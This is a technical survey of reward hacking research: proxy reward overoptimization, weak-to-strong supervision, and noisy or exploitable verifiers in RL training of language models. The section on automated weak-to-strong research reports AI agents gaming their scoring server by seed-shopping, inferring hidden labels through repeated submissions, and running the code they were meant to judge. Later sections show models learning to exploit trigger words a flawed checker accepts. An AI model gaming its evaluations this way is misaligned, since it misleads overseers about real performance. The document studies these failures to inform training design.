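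Random error alone would make optimization less efficient, but it would not make the gold score fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise were normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of gold score on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length, and the policy may then write answers that are much too long.

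### What the gold model isolates

Because the gold model can label any amount of data and score any answer, researchers can vary one factor and hold the others fixed. When the policy and data were fixed, larger proxies had a smaller β, so overoptimization set in later and did less harm. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy size.

With the proxy's size fixed, training it on more comparisons gave better gold scores. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons didn't help, but one pass over 8,000 different ones did. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one of 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy, though two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

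The researchers also tried a KL divergence penalty. It raised the proxy score at a given divergence without raising the gold score, so it affected the gold score in the same way as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

The design can't detect errors where the gold model's judgments differ from people's. In the riddle, the gold model scored "pothole" above the usual answer, "sponge". If a proxy learns this preference and the policy starts writing about potholes, the experiment counts the change as an improvement. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, and add that human labelers may also choose answers that only appear to match what they want. Gold and proxy models may also make similar mistakes because they start from similar pretrained models, and the experiment would then understate the harm that real proxies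 cause.

### The missing run on the gold reward

Gao and colleagues trained no policy on the gold model's score, so their design has a corrupted-reward run but no true-reward run. The fall in gold score after its peak measures the loss from optimizing for too long, but not the total loss from the proxy's errors. Suppose the gold score peaks at a gain of 1. A policy optimized on the gold score might gain 1.1 at the same distance, which would make the proxy nearly as good as the gold score up to that point, or it might gain 3, which would mean that optimizing the proxy missed most of the available improvement. The published curves would look the same in both cases.

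For best-of-n selection, the missing run would take almost no extra work. The gold model has already scored the generated answers, so researchers would only have to pick the one with the highest gold score. For reinforcement learning, they would need to run a large gold model throughout training.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained some policies on the true reward and others on a proxy. Early on, some of the proxy-trained policies earned more true reward than those trained on it, although their true reward later leveled off or declined. The explanation is reward variance, which measures how much a reward model's scores vary across the answers the policy is likely to give. A model that scores every good answer 0.51 and every bad one 0.50 ranks them perfectly but gives the policy little to learn from. Razin and colleagues prove a lower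 bound on training time that scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller raises the bound tenfold. If the true reward has low variance, training on it can be slow too, so the run's learning curve matters as much as its final score.

### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used the gold-model design to test a recovery method in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five proxies on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The proxies tend to agree on familiar answers, so strong disagreement suggests at least one is wrong. The researchers combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

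Suppose five proxies give one answer scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, while four of them give another answer 0.5 and the fifth gives it 4.0. The second answer has the higher mean, at 1.2 against 1.0, but the first has the higher minimum, at 0.9 against 0.5. The first also scores higher under the variance penalty with a weight of 0.5, at almost 1.0 against 0.22.

The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxies in the main experiments had 44 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In half the experiments, the researchers flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. The single-proxy baseline averages the results from the same five proxies that make up the ensemble, so the ensemble's advantage can't come from a lucky choice of proxy.

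In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. Averaging the proxies' scores worked well with clean labels but still led to overoptimization with noisy ones, while taking the lowest score or penalizing variance prevented it. All three methods use the same five proxies, so the difference under noise comes from the more conservative scoring of the last two, not from the extra models.

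Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious methods reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering performance. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. In the main comparison, Coste and colleagues chose each method's penalty based on its final gold score, which designers without a gold model could not do.

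A 75 percent improvement is also hard to interpret without a true-reward run. If a single proxy gains 1 point and an ensemble gains 1.75, the recovery fraction is 0.75 when a policy trained on the gold score would gain 2, but only 0.19 when that policy would gain 5. *InfoRM* (2024) tests a different kind of reward model in the same design and also lacks a true-reward run. Its baselines are the starting policy, a standard reward model with and without a KL penalty, and an ensemble.

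### Retraining the proxy

Designers can also collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and train a new proxy on them. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict that the final gold score rises by βd ln k if k successive proxies each cover an equal part of a total distance d. For four proxies, the rise is about 1.4βd. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same from one proxy to the next.

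Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, using eight random seeds for nearly every setting. Overoptimization generally shrank from round to round, but most methods improved little after the third, and a small amount remained after the fourth. The proxies became more robust over the rounds, so the assumption of constant coefficients does not seem to hold.

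Training each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results. By the fourth round, such a proxy has four times as much data as the first one, so the gain combines the effects of newer data and more data. Wolf and colleagues also tested proxies trained on a constant amount of data, sampled from all rounds.

### The 2026 revision of the scaling law

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September 2026, propose a law that includes this number directly. If M is the number of comparisons and K the largest KL divergence allowed, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

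√min(ln M, K)

The derivation uses a simple model in which the gold scores of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M random draws lies about σ√(2 ln 2M) above the average, so no use of the comparisons can gain more than this. Separately, a policy within a divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information, so the smaller of the two limits applies.

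More data therefore helps very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √ln M from 2.53 to 3.55, an increase of 40 percent for 500 times the data. Under the model, the amount of optimization, K, should grow in step with ln M, because a smaller K wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimization.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and evaluated them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n selection reached at any n. With the smallest proxy and clean labels, a linear fit in √ln M explained 99.2 percent of the variance in these peaks, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M.

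The evidence for the square root is weaker. A line in ln M explained 99.0 percent in the same test, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √ln M did. Statistical tests favored √ln M for the two larger proxies with clean labels, but not for the smallest. The experiments establish that returns to data diminish roughly logarithmically, and they moderately support √ln M as the exact form.

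The earlier curves from Gao and colleagues show the whole course of optimization for a given proxy, including the decline. The revised law gives the height of the peak, which levels off once K exceeds ln M. It doesn't predict how much a policy loses by going past the peak, and it has no counterpart to the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues observed.

The revision also leaves the curve for reinforcement learning untested, because Aouad and colleagues trained no policies. Besides best-of-n selection, they reweighted the existing answers in favor of those with high proxy scores, which approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Their theory partly substitutes for the missing true-reward run. At n = 8,192 the divergence is about 8, so if gold scores were normally distributed, even selection by the gold score could gain at most √16 = 4 standard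 deviations, though the actual scores were somewhat skewed in the four prompts they examined.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

In the gold-model design, the standard is a larger model than the one being trained on its labels. Burns and colleagues reversed the sizes, because they wanted to know what happens when people supervise models more capable than themselves. Their experiments have three steps:

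1. A small model trains on correct labels and becomes the weak supervisor. It then labels new examples, with errors.
2. A large model, the strong student, trains on these weak labels.
3. An identical large model trains on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling.

A large pretrained model trained on a weaker model's labels might copy the errors in those labels. But it may already be able to do the task, in which case the labels only have to specify which task to do. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested this with models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks, chess puzzles, and the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

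They score the student by the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Students trained on weak labels without a special method nearly always beat their supervisors. The PGR of the largest students was often above 50 percent on the language tasks. On chess it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, and on reward modeling it was usually about 10 percent. The low result for reward modeling matters most here because a reward model trained on weak labels would then supply the observed reward for another model.

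The best method on the language tasks was a confidence loss, an extra training term that strengthens the student's own predictions even where they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. It did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small.

For reward modeling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the answers, without preference labels. This also improves a model trained on correct labels, so they gave the same extra training to the model that served as the strong ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) still rose by 10 to 20 percentage points. If they had kept the old ceiling, part of the increase would have come from better general training rather than better use of the weak labels.

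### Why the performance gap recovered is not the recovery fraction

The PGR uses the supervisor's score as its floor, while the recovery fraction uses the ordinarily trained student's score. The following scores are invented.

| Model | Accuracy | PGR | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 60 | 0 | – |
| Student, ordinary training | 70 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Student, special method | 76 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
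| Strong ceiling | 80 | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary student has a PGR of 0.5 although nobody has applied a recovery method. This half of the gap measures what a strong model achieves by itself when its labels are faulty. If a study reports the PGR of both students, a reader can convert one measure into the other:

recovery fraction = (PGR with method − PGR without) / (1 − PGR without)

For the confidence loss, this gives (0.80 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.73. The figure is approximate because the published values are medians over many tasks.

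The PGR also depends on how long the student trains. With unlimited data, ordinary training would teach the student to imitate the supervisor perfectly, and the PGR would be zero. On reward modeling, students with much weaker supervisors often improved and then got worse within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from theoretical bounds, in which the main limits are the quality of the weak model and overfitting to its labels.

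These experiments don't use reinforcement learning. The student gets a fixed set of labels and can't seek out cases that the supervisor misjudges, so a high PGR doesn't show that a reward model would withstand optimization. Burns and colleagues leave that question to later work. The gold-model design could test this by training a policy against the student and scoring the policy with the source of the correct labels.

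They also give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting human judgments, including mistaken ones, whereas these students had no special practice at imitating small models. The students' pretraining data also contained human-level solutions to many of the tasks, which may make that knowledge easier to bring out than superhuman abilities.

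### Which errors the student inherits

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) explains why a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate its student will be. It studies students whose predictions are linear in their training labels, a much simpler case than a fine-tuned language model. Such a student learns the label errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

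Unlabeled data aren't always enough to tell such situations apart. Li and Cai construct two worlds with the same inputs, weak labels and trained students, but different correct answers. In one world, a student trained on one supervisor's labels has a squared error 1 point higher than the supervisor's, and in the other it is 3 points lower. This is the same obstacle as in the No Free Lunch theorem. As in an audit, a limited number of correct labels can settle the question, and the number needed depends on how much the available data leave undetermined. Li and Cai also prove that a student can beat its own supervision without beating the best single supervisor or coming close to the strong ceiling, so a positive PGR doesn't establish how much loss remains.

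*Trust Functions* (2026) tries to remove the harmful labels before training. Its method uses a model's internal activations to learn which weak labels to trust. It is meant for cases where the new data differ from the supervisor's training data and confident errors can disrupt the student's training.

### Automated research on the performance gap

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. Ordinary training on weak labels was one of the four methods, so its PGR was at most 0.23, and the agents' recovery fraction was at least 0.96.

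The agents' best method also worked on two tasks they had not used to develop it. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the method's PGR was 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second method tested reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding.

The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server without limit and receive a PGR for each submission. This PGR was their observed reward, and they found ways to exploit it. Some tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest. Others changed the prediction for one test example at a time and inferred the correct label from the change in score. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, which bypassed both the supervisor and the student. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.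 The results on new tasks are better evidence than the PGR of 0.97 on the chat task, because the agents had tuned their methods against the chat scores.

In a trial with Anthropic's production training system, one of the agents' methods raised Claude Sonnet 4's score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the method that reached 0.97 would work at that scale.

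## Adding errors to a correct checker

A gold reward model only approximates human judgment. Researchers can avoid this problem by using tasks whose answers a program can check, either by comparing a math answer with the known solution or by running code against tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on the results of these checks and has become a standard way to improve mathematical reasoning and programming.

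With a reliable checker, researchers can also run a controlled experiment. They change some of the checker's verdicts during training and score every trained model with the unchanged checker. Training on the unchanged verdicts gives the true-reward run, and training on the changed ones gives a corrupted-reward run. The two runs match in everything else, and the researchers know the rate and pattern of the errors because they added them. They still have to assume that the original checker is correct. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, point out that a program can pass a finite set of tests and still fail on other inputs.

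### How GRPO uses the verdicts

Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and the checker gives each one a reward r. GRPO turns the reward into an advantage, which measures how the response compares with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the checker accepts two of eight responses, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted response has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one has an advantage of −0.58.

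Only differences in reward within a group affect learning, so adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing. If the checker accepts all eight responses or rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### The expected reward under random errors

Suppose that the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right answer with probability b, whatever else the response contains. A wrong answer then earns a on average and a right one earns 1 − b. The gap between them, which is 1 for a correct checker, shrinks to

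J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a wrong answer earns 0.1 on average, a right answer earns 0.8, and J, the difference, is 0.7. In general, the expected observed reward is a + J × true reward. GRPO removes the constant a when it subtracts the group mean, so random errors weaken the signal without changing its direction, as long as J is positive.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) work out what this implies for GRPO in *Rate or Fate?*. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks toward zero, as long as the model sometimes gives a right answer. If J is zero, the checker accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and training has no systematic effect. If J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. On this analysis, random errors that leave J positive change the speed of learning but not its end result.

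A KL penalty, which holds the model close to its starting point, changes that prediction. The model settles where the effects of the penalty and the reward balance. A smaller J weakens the reward's effect, so random errors lower the final accuracy too.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the observed rewards, σ. Rad and colleagues show that the average advantage of right answers therefore exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ. The table applies this formula to large groups with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2.

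| Share of right answers | Gap in advantage, correct checker | Gap in advantage, with errors | Share of gap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 2.05 | 45% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% |
| 95% | 4.59 | 1.65 | 36% |

When nearly all responses are wrong, or nearly all are right, σ is small and GRPO magnifies the few exceptions. Random errors increase σ and undo much of this magnification. They therefore weaken the training signal on very hard and very easy prompts by considerably more than the 30 percent implied by J alone.

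The added errors also make training more erratic. If all eight responses in a group are wrong, a correct checker gives no signal. With a = 0.1, there is a 57 percent chance that the checker accepts at least one of them. If it accepts only one, that response gets an advantage of 2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. These mistaken updates favor different wrong answers each time and tend to cancel out over many prompts.

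### A test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues tested the predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They flipped each verdict independently, used no KL penalty, and ran each setting five times for 1,410 training steps. The untrained model solved 12.8 percent of the 594 validation problems on its first attempt.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training | Change |
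|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

As predicted, training improved the model when J was positive and harmed it when J was negative. Even a slightly negative J destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. The length limit may account for some of this loss, because responses can get longer as a model deteriorates, and the training software gave zero reward to any that exceeded the limit.

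For positive J, the gains are roughly proportional to J. The run with J = 0.7 gained 73 percent as much as the true-reward run, and the two runs with J = 0.3 gained 31 percent on average. Either slower learning or a permanently lower ceiling would produce this pattern when every run stops at the same step. Rad and colleagues leave open where the runs would have ended with more training.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether extra computing power closes the accuracy gap. It trained two smaller Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and added false positives and false negatives to the checker's verdicts. The gap persisted even when the models wrote many more responses per prompt, though longer training might still have closed it.

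The two runs with J = 0.3 differ because false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formulas for the last stage of training, but those formulas predict the opposite, since they imply that a model eliminates its last wrong answers faster when the checker has no false negatives. The J/σ formula explains the result better. When 13 percent of answers are right, the gap in advantage is 1.55 with false negatives alone and 0.68 with false positives alone. In groups of eight, the size used here, the two gaps are closer, at about 0.75 and 0.60, because many groups contain no accepted response. As accuracy rises, the order eventually reverses and false negatives become the more harmful random error.

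### Flipping whole groups or single responses

Plesner and colleagues kept the error rate fixed and varied which verdicts flipped together. They trained a model on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, and the model wrote 16 responses per problem. The reward was the share of tests passed, with a penalty of 0.25 for a response without a code block. The table gives the best validation score, in percent of tests passed, when 10 percent of verdicts were wrong.

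| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (true-reward run) | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| All verdicts for a whole group | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| One test, for a whole group | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| All tests for a single response | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| Each test of each response separately | 85.4 | 87.5 |

Errors shared by the whole group lowered performance by at most 1.4 points, while errors in single responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6. Most of these settings had only one or two seeds, so the exact differences are uncertain.

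The way GRPO computes advantages may explain this. Flipping a whole group turns every reward r into 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage and leaves its size unchanged. The ranking within a group is therefore always either entirely right or entirely reversed. If a group is flipped with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the correct one, or 80 percent of it when p is 10 percent.

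Errors in single responses also give J = 0.8, but they increase the standard deviation of rewards in nearly uniform groups. In a group of 16 with pass-or-fail rewards, where each response has a 95 percent chance of being right, flipping single responses leaves about 64 percent of the average gap in advantage between right and wrong answers, compared with 80 percent for whole-group flips. Plesner and colleagues caution that the algebra alone doesn't show which pattern leads to better performance on new problems.

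They tested whole-group flips at higher rates on Qwen3 8B, with three to six seeds per rate. Averaged over two late evaluations, the drop in score stayed below 1 point at rates up to 20 percent and reached 2 points at 30 percent. The best score fell by 8 points at 40 percent and by 30 points at 50 percent. The tolerance at low rates is less certain than it looks, because the 95 percent confidence interval at 20 percent runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

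At an error rate of 50 percent, J is zero, yet the best score averaged 59.9, compared with 48.7 before training. The researchers had flipped only the test results and left the penalty for missing code intact, so the model could still learn to produce a code block. A run meant to have no useful reward can therefore improve if part of the reward is left uncorrupted.

In a further experiment, Plesner and colleagues crossed five false-positive rates with five false-negative rates to see which kind of error does more harm. For each group of responses, the program decided at random whether to turn all failures into passes and, independently, whether to turn all passes into failures. If it made only one of these changes, every response had the same reward and GRPO learned nothing from that group. If it made both, all the advantages changed sign. With rates of 10 and 30 percent, the advantages keep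 their correct sign with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, change sign with probability 0.03, and are zero otherwise. Swapping the two rates gives the same probabilities, so, apart from effects of the format penalty, the 25 runs can't show which error is worse.

### How much noise a model tolerates

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) also reversed all verdicts for a question at once, but they trained with PPO, which estimates advantages with a separate network instead of comparing responses within a group. With 40 percent of questions flipped, where J is only 0.2, Qwen-2.5-7B rose from about 5 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, to a peak of 72.02 percent, compared with 75.85 percent under the true reward. At a flip rate of 50 percent, where J is zero, training failed.

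Llama-3.1-8B tolerated flips far less well than Qwen. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies of checker errors, report that its training collapsed at 30 percent flips, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen's stronger reasoning before training. The Qwen result may also overstate how much a model can learn from a noisy checker, since some Qwen models improve on MATH-500 even with random rewards.

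Lv and colleagues chose to flip whole questions because they believed that errors in single responses would only slow training. Plesner and colleagues found the opposite under GRPO, where errors in single responses did more harm than errors across whole questions. The two studies differ in algorithm, task and models, and nobody has run both error patterns under both algorithms with the same task and models.

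Both studies drew new errors throughout training instead of building in a lasting flaw. Plesner and colleagues made a new random choice each time a prompt came up. Lv and colleagues had 57,000 problems and showed 150 training steps with a batch size of 128, too few to go through the set once. The models therefore could not learn which questions had unreliable verdicts, but real test suites can repeat the same mistake throughout training.

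Plesner and colleagues also replaced the test program with a judge, a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, Qwen3 8B reached 87.1. With a judge of 4 billion, it peaked at 70.4 and fell to 65.2 while the judge's reward kept rising. They trained only once with each judge, and the judges differed in both the number and the kind of their errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the gap.

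### False positives that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues isolated the effect of error type by comparing random and systematic errors added to the same checker. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps and tested them with the correct checker on 500 new problems. Before training, the models solved 20.6 and 16.2 percent of the problems, respectively.

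| Error added to the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (true-reward run) | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers with a certain formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
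| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Qwen scored 3.4 points lower when the checker accepted half of all wrong answers at random, and 85 points lower when the checker accepted every response containing "python". The results were broadly similar across three seeds and in a larger OLMo model with 32 billion parameters.

Measuring the checker's error rate before training would not have revealed the problem. While "python" is rare in the responses, the checker makes few mistakes and J is close to 1. As the model learns to use the word, the false-positive rate rises toward 1 and J falls toward 0.

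"Certainly" and "python" led to different outcomes because of the behavior that came with each word. With "Certainly", Qwen put the word at the start of an otherwise ordinary solution. Once nearly every response contained it, the checker accepted almost everything, so all the advantages went to zero and learning stopped. The model kept the arithmetic it had learned so far. With "python", each reward also reinforced the habit of inventing a result instead of doing the sum.

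Sampling the untrained Qwen with less randomness raised its score from 20.6 percent to 53.3, so the plateau at 64.3 is a smaller improvement than the starting point suggests.

Systematic false negatives were much less harmful, because a model could get around them only by giving a correct answer in another form. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than in the true-reward run.

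### Which triggers cause a plateau or a collapse

Egashira and colleagues explain the outcomes by two properties of a trigger that they measure before training, its frequency and its conditional advantage. The conditional advantage is the average advantage that the correct checker would give to all responses containing the trigger.

Suppose that 20 percent of responses are right. The correct checker gives a right answer an advantage of 2 and a wrong one −0.5. If half of the responses with "Certainly" are right, the conditional advantage of "Certainly" is 0.75. If every response with "python" is wrong, the conditional advantage of "python" is −0.5. The sign shows whether the behavior that accompanies the trigger tends to help or hurt.

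To test the rule, they trained OLMo with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers, one phrase per run. These four examples show the pattern.

| Trigger | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

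Frequent triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause a collapse. In the run with the trigger "reason step by", the model eventually repeated the instructions in its prompt instead of answering. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau, whether they were frequent or fairly rare, because they became more common along with right answers. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage faded and did little harm.

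The rare, harmful triggers probably fade because the model has two ways to earn reward, and the more common one spreads first. If right answers become frequent before the trigger does, using the trigger adds little reward. In the limiting case, the model never produces the trigger. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" in this experiment, and its run looked like one with a correct checker.

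The effect also depends on how often the checker rewards the trigger. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with a checker that only sometimes accepted wrong answers containing the word. When it accepted them 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50 percent, the models did not exploit the word, and training was almost normal. At that rate, a wrong answer with "python" earned 0.5 on average, compared with 1 for a right answer, whereas both earn 1 when the checker always accepts the trigger.

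Conditional advantage depends only on the correct checker's verdicts, so it is the same however often the trigger earns reward. A conditional advantage that is too low therefore can't explain the result at 50 percent, as Gupta and Joshi claim it does. A full rule would need a third quantity, which is how often the trigger earns reward.

Even without a trigger word, which wrong answers a checker accepts can matter more than how many it accepts. One comparison used two checkers that accepted wrong answers close to the correct result, one on both sides of it and the other on only one side. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it pushed the model toward consistently overestimating or underestimating.

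Rewarding useful phrases can improve accuracy for a while. Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for using 40 phrases and words such as "we know that", whether or not its answer was right. The model reached 70.21 percent on MATH-500, close to the score of the run that used the true reward. Its accuracy later declined because it kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space for an answer. An association between certain phrases and correct answers before training therefore doesn't guarantee that the association will last.

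Calculating the conditional advantage requires knowing the trigger and having correct verdicts, so the rule is more useful for explaining known flaws than for warning of unknown ones. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes attacking the checker with automatically generated responses before training to find unknown flaws. It uses realistic bugs as examples, such as a checker that accepts the first number in a response or treats printed text as proof that a program works. A simple search found wrong answers that received high rewards from such checkers.

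### Correction methods as recovery runs

A recovery run in this design trains on the corrupted verdicts with some method for undoing the errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two corrections. The backward correction has the same form as the one in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*. It replaces each observed reward r by

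(r − a) / (1 − a − b)

This restores the averages for right and wrong answers to 1 and 0 but increases the variance, especially when J is close to zero.

If a and b are the same for all prompts, applying this formula before GRPO computes the advantages has no effect, because GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which removes any constant shift and scaling. Cai and colleagues therefore correct after that step. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, 2025) does the same, estimating the flip rates and using them to remove the bias from the training signal.

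Egashira and colleagues remark that the correction by Cai and colleagues effectively changes the learning rate. This suggests adding an uncorrected run with a higher learning rate as another control. If it did as well as the recovery run, the benefit would come from larger steps and not from knowledge of the errors.

The second method of Cai and colleagues, the forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate, as *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) also notes. Designers can estimate that rate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a second checker. The table compares the corrections with other recovery methods. The results in rows 1, 2, 4 and 6 come from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

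| Recovery method | Extra information | Kind of error tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward correction | False-negative rate | False negatives that depend on format | Score of 31.2, against 20.4 without correction |
| Noise-corrected GRPO | Estimated flip rates | Random flips, and errors of learned reward models | Up to 6.7 points gained in mathematics with reward models |
| Bonus for reasoning phrases (Lv and colleagues) | List of phrases | Low scores from a weak reward model | Net loss rate against a stronger reward model cut from 25% to 8% |
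| Second opinion on rejected answers | Small checking model | False negatives of a rule-based checker | 2.6 to 2.8 points gained |
| Alternation with the correct checker (Egashira and colleagues) | Correct verdicts on some steps | Exploitable false positives | Plateaus mostly removed, collapse prevented with frequent use |
| Judge retrained on known triggers | Examples of the triggers | Exploitable false positives of a model used as judge | All eight collapses prevented |

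The gains from correction depend on how badly the uncorrected run does. In the experiments with noise-corrected GRPO, random flips lowered uncorrected scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending strongly on the model. Gupta and Joshi note that those runs had a KL penalty but no clipping, the usual limit on how far one update can change the model. In a brief test, restoring clipping raised the uncorrected baseline by about 6 points. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore have come from compensating for an unusually fragile training setup.

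Both corrections assume that an error depends only on whether the answer is right. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction didn't help, even with the true error rates, in experiments by Zhu and Kang, who replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers from the model itself. An average rate doesn't show which questions have a wrong reference answer, and on those questions training reinforces the model's own mistakes.

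No study in the survey tested either correction on an exploitable false positive. The "python" experiment shows why a correction would probably fail there. The false-positive rate changes as the model learns the trigger, so an estimate made before training soon becomes wrong. An up-to-date estimate would not help for long either, because the backward correction divides by J, which approaches zero.

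Alternating with the correct checker did work on exploitable errors. For triggers that caused a plateau, correct verdicts on one step in ten were mostly enough. For "python", training still collapsed at that rate, and preventing the collapse took correct verdicts on every second step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning. The flawed checker then accepted every answer, so the model learned only from the steps with correct verdicts. A run trained only on those steps would show whether the flawed checker contributed anything useful.

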